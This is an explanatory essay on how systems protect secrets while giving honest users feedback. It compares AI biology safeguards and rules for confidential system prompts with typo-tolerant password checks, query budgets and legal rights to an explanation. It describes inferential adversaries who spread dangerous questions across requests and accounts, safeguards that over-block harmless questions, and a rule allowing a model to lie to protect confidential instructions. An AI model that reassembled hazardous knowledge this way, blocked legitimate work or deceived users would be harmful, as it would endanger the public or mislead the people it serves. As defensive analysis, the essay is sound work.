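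Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It calls this judgment conservative because it can't be sure the model has reached that level. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, partly because the model made errors that only an expert would catch. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

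The main safeguard for ordinary users is based on subject matter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. An attacker can still collect these replies, but they are likely to reveal less than Fable 5's would.

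This also catches people with harmless questions. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), at Fable 5's launch, that its safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% that August but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

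Some researchers can get around the restriction by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos. The application gives Anthropic information about the asker that no single question contains.

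### Harm spread over many requests

To stop an inferential adversary, a service would ideally track what each person has already learned. Two systems from 2026 do something like this for less dangerous secrets. AdvGuard does so for system prompts, and Muttineni and colleagues' system records what each student has learned from a tutor.

Neither method carries over easily to hazardous knowledge. AdvGuard looks for someone who keeps rephrasing one request, but an inferential adversary's questions may have little in common. The tutoring record works because each exercise has a known solution with a limited number of steps. A dangerous project can be done in many ways, and most of the steps may also be part of ordinary research. A microbiology student could ask a long series of related questions just to finish a thesis.

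A service that links requests from different accounts might catch an attacker who uses several. But Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that its rejections can then reveal what other people have asked. Even a complete record of a user's requests to one company would omit what they had learned from another company's chatbot, an open model on their own computer or a library.

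## What does withholding feedback cost honest users, and can it be avoided?

Filters, vague error messages and limits on questions all affect honest users, who usually far outnumber attackers. But a system can sometimes help honest users and still protect its secret. For example, researchers found a way to correct mistyped passwords, a very common mistake, while giving attackers almost no advantage.

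### Logins that forgive a typo

Most login pages reject a password if the user has left caps lock on. By 2011, Facebook was accepting passwords with this mistake, or with the wrong case in the first letter. Accepting typos lets each guess cover several passwords. The media and some security professionals criticized companies that did this, apparently because they assumed it must speed up guessing.

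Chatterjee, Athalye and colleagues (2016) tested that assumption in *pASSWORD tYPOS and How to Correct Them Securely*. Their login first checks the password as typed. If that fails, it tries a few altered versions, for example with the case of every letter switched, the case of the first letter switched, or the last character removed. If one of these matches, it lets the user in. The page still shows only whether the login succeeded, never what the mistake was. The site also stores passwords in the same scrambled form as before, so the change doesn't help a thief who steals the password file.

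To find out which mistakes are common, the researchers had 4,362 online workers type passwords from an old leak. The workers mistyped 4.5% of them, and a second group using touchscreens mistyped 9.0%. Simple rules could correct about a fifth of the first group's typos.

The researchers then measured real logins at Dropbox, a file-storage company, for 24 hours. They recorded which failed attempts the three rules above would have fixed, but didn't use the rules to let anyone in. The rules would have fixed about 9% of the failures. Of the users who tried to log in that day, 3% never succeeded, even though the rules would have fixed at least one of their attempts.

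To measure the effect on security, Chatterjee and colleagues simulated attacks on leaked passwords. The table shows how often an attacker would break into an account from the phpBB leak, assuming the attacker knows exactly how common each password is.

| Guesses allowed | No corrections | Three corrections, always tried | Three corrections, tried selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75% | 2.94% | 2.75% |
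| 100 | 5.50% | 5.78% | 5.51% |
| 1,000 | 12.71% | 13.72% | 13.13% |

Checking up to four passwords per guess makes an attacker less than four times as successful, because attackers try popular passwords first, and the altered versions of a popular password are mostly strings that hardly anyone uses. There are exceptions, such as "password" and "password1", which are both popular and differ only by the last character.

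The worst result came from a leak of Myspace passwords, where five corrections and 1,000 guesses raised the attacker's success rate from 9.5% to 12.5%. Real attackers don't know exactly how common each password is. When the simulated attacker had to estimate this from a different leak, correcting the two capitalization mistakes raised the success rate by at most 0.28 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

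### When is a correction free?

Chatterjee and colleagues also proved what they call the free corrections theorem. For any list of typos, a login system can correct some of them without making the best possible attack more successful.

The site sets a query budget of $q$ guesses. For each attempt, the login may check corrections along with the submitted password only if the share of users who have any of these passwords is no larger than the share who have the $q$-th most popular password. Otherwise it drops some or all of the corrections.

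Suppose an attacker gets ten guesses and 0.1% of users have the tenth most popular password. If someone types an unusual string, and only 0.02% of users have either that string or one of its altered versions, the login checks them all. But if someone types "password1", which 0.2% of users have, the login checks only that, not "password". A guess that covers several passwords is therefore never better than guessing one of the ten most popular passwords alone, so the attacker's best plan is still to try those ten.

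The proof assumes the site has the exact frequency of each password and each typo, which no real site has. The selective login in the table used estimates from the typing study and a different leak, so it still gave the attacker a small advantage. The theorem also compares only the best possible attacks, so a less skillful attacker might still gain something from the corrections.

Selective correction keeps most of the benefit for honest users. In a simulation, an exact login accepted 95.64% of first attempts, one that always tried three corrections accepted 96.28%, and the selective one accepted 96.20%, about seven-eighths of the possible improvement. The researchers warn that a login that runs fewer checks for popular passwords may respond faster, revealing that a guess was popular. They recommend running the same number of extra checks after every failed attempt.

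Later systems correct more kinds of mistake. TypTop (Chatterjee et al., 2017) stores a user's wrong attempts in encrypted form and learns which typos that person tends to make. *Making more extensive and efficient typo-tolerant password checkers* proposes a design that corrects up to 57% of typos, compared with up to 32% for the best earlier system.

### The cost of an uninformative reply

The Dropbox results also show how much time users lose when the only feedback on a mistyped password is "wrong". Almost 20% of users who failed at first would have got in a minute sooner if the login had corrected their typos. Across everyone who used the site that day, the delays added up to several person-months.

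Some of this burden on honest users could be avoided without changing the password check. Because of the study, Dropbox added a caps-lock warning to its login page, and early results suggested that it cut caps-lock errors by about 75%. The warning depends only on the state of the keyboard, so it reveals nothing about the password to an attacker.

The loss from an AI refusal is harder to measure because the user never sees the answer they would have received. Experiments on safe-completions, OpenAI's alternative to refusal training, suggest that some of this loss is unnecessary, since replies became more helpful without becoming less safe. OpenAI extended this approach to its written rules for models in September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said it expected "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries".

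An unexplained refusal does more harm when the person needs to challenge a decision than when they can just try again, as with a mistyped password. A rejected loan applicant may not know what to fix or whether the lender made an error.

### Legal duties to explain

If a lender revealed its scoring method, competitors could copy it and applicants could adjust their answers to pass. But under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. However, the reason can be a hint such as "length of residence", and the lender doesn't have to reveal how many years would have been enough.

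The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for services that host users' content, such as social networks. If a service removes a post or suspends an account because the content was illegal or broke its terms, it must generally give the user clear and specific reasons, including the facts behind the decision and whether software made it. The rule doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, where an explanation could help spammers get past the filter.

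In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens when an explanation conflicts with a trade secret. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, so she couldn't tell why the company had turned her down.

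The court ruled that people in this position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

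That kind of explanation can reveal more than the US example does. If a lender tells an applicant that another 200 euros of monthly income would have been enough, the applicant learns the exact cutoff for someone in their circumstances. People who compared many such explanations could learn a lot about the scoring method.

The court addressed this problem by involving a third party. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person should receive. National law can't make a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. Review by a regulator or court lets someone check the company's reasons without publishing them, but it is slow and expensive compared with an error message, so it suits a disputed credit assessment much better than millions of chatbot refusals.

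### False replies

A system could give a false reply instead of explaining an error or refusing to answer. ML-KEM does this through implicit rejection, returning an unrelated key when a message has been altered. An honest user whose message was damaged isn't misled for long, because the connection fails and the software can try again.

Someone given a false answer may have no such warning. Suppose a tutor protected its answer key by giving the wrong verdict one time in ten. A student who solved a problem correctly might then abandon a sound method. Random errors would slow down someone trying to extract the answers, but honest students would also learn things that aren't true.

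Withheld feedback is less likely to mislead honest users if they know the rule for withholding it. A contestant on a leaderboard that uses the Ladder may see an old score after submitting a better entry, but the organizer can explain beforehand that small improvements won't show. A cover story can't be explained beforehand, because it protects a secret only while people believe it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, mostly has them refuse rather than lie. It tells them to keep the wording of their hidden instructions private and to avoid "confirming or denying the existence of confidential instructions" without permission. In one example, a model has instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that", because "yes" would reveal the instruction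 and "no" would be a lie.

Like a "neither confirm nor deny" reply, a refusal protects a secret word only if the model also refuses when asked about other words. OpenAI therefore tells models to refuse whenever a user explicitly probes for privileged information, and to make sure the refusal itself reveals nothing.

OpenAI also tries to keep secrecy from misleading honest users. If a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. Switching units without comment would count as misleading the user. But a developer can override this protection by marking the instruction as confidential.

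The Model Spec makes one exception to the rule against lying. A user may construct a question to which even a refusal would reveal something, so that "the assistant's only option may be to lie". The model may then lie as a last resort to protect information explicitly marked as confidential, or when the user is clearly trying to trick it in bad faith. The second condition depends on judging intent, and an honest user may also have a good reason to ask about hidden instructions, such as to find out whether a shopping assistant has been told to promote one brand.

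OpenAI has revised the document since, but its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter about lying. Claude may decline to reveal its instructions, but it shouldn't claim to have none.

### Keeping the secret away from the helper

If the part of a system that writes the help never has access to the secret, its help can't reveal the secret. The caps-lock warning is the simplest example.

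The typo-tolerant login works in a similar way, even though it corrects mistakes in a secret. It generates variations of what the person typed without using the stored password. A separate check then compares each variation with the stored password and returns a match or no match. If the login instead described how the attempt differed from the stored password, a single wrong guess could reveal most of the password.

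Developers can often divide other systems like this, for example by enforcing a bank's transfer limit outside its chatbot. They have to decide what the helper needs to know. But the helper can't explain a mistake that it would need the secret to detect. A caps-lock warning, for instance, doesn't help someone who has typed the password for a different account.

### Setting a query budget

When the reply has to depend on the secret, the alternative is to limit the number of replies. Suppose a bank sends its customers random six-digit codes and allows ten guesses at each. There are a million possible codes, so an attacker who tries ten different ones will succeed with a probability of

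$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is good protection for any one customer. But an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into can make ten guesses at each of many accounts. With $A$ accounts, $q$ guesses at each and $N$ possible codes, the expected number of successes is

$$\frac{A \times q}{N}$$

Without exceeding the limit on any account, the attacker succeeds once on average with 100,000 accounts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. With a million accounts, the average is ten.

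The problem is much worse with passwords that people choose themselves. In the phpBB simulation, an attacker with ten guesses per account got into 2.75% of the accounts, 2,750 times the rate for random six-digit codes.

Lengthening the code helps more than tightening the limit on guesses. Cutting the limit from ten guesses to five would halve the attacker's successes, while adding two digits to the code would divide them by 100 and add a second or two of typing for each customer. A service can also watch for unusual activity across accounts. Dropbox, for example, rejects some login attempts before checking the password if they come from network addresses associated with automated attacks. But attackers can spread their guesses over many addresses, and a single limit for the whole service would let them use up everyone else's attempts.

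Even a limit on wrong guesses per account can lock out honest users. *DALock* (2020), a study of ways to limit password guessing, cites earlier research that found roughly 7.5% of login attempts are mistakes. If mistakes were independent, a limit of three wrong attempts would lock out about one honest login in 2,400, and a limit of five about one in 420,000. The real rates are probably higher, because someone who misremembers a password or has caps lock on is likely to repeat the mistake. An attacker can also deliberately lock out an account's owner by using up the allowed guesses.

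Correcting typos can make a limit on attempts work better because honest users need fewer tries. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that it might also make attacks easier to detect, since a larger share of the remaining failures would come from attackers.

### Why tutors and general assistants are harder to protect

These two designs work well for passwords and codes because the system only has to recognize the right answer. A tutor also has to explain why an answer is wrong. Without the solution, it may miss the mistake or "correct" something that was right. A capable model can also solve most school exercises, so it can still reveal the answer without an answer key in its instructions.

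A query budget, which limits how many questions a user can ask, doesn't suit a tutor. One unguarded reply can give away the whole solution, while a struggling student may need ten careful hints. The students who most need help would reach a strict limit first. Checking each reply for the answer avoids this problem, but it can miss hints that leave the student almost nothing to do, and it can block useful hints.

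The training that lets a general assistant explain how a disease spreads may also let it troubleshoot a dangerous experiment. Developers can remove some hazardous material from the training data, but much of the remaining knowledge has both harmless and harmful uses. Putting all of that knowledge in a separate component would also take it away from doctors and students.

OpenAI's Model Spec uses a rule about behavior instead. A model may translate restricted text that a user provides or improve its grammar, because the user already has the content and the added risk is small. But it must not "clarify or correct instructions" meant for harmful activities, or fill in missing parts. This restricts the model to what the user already knows, much as the typo-tolerant login works only from what the user typed. Unlike the login, the model still has the knowledge it is supposed to leave out, so the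 protection depends on the model following the rule every time.

A query budget wouldn't suit a general assistant, because honest users may ask thousands of harmless questions, while a dishonest user with a failed experiment might need only one answer.
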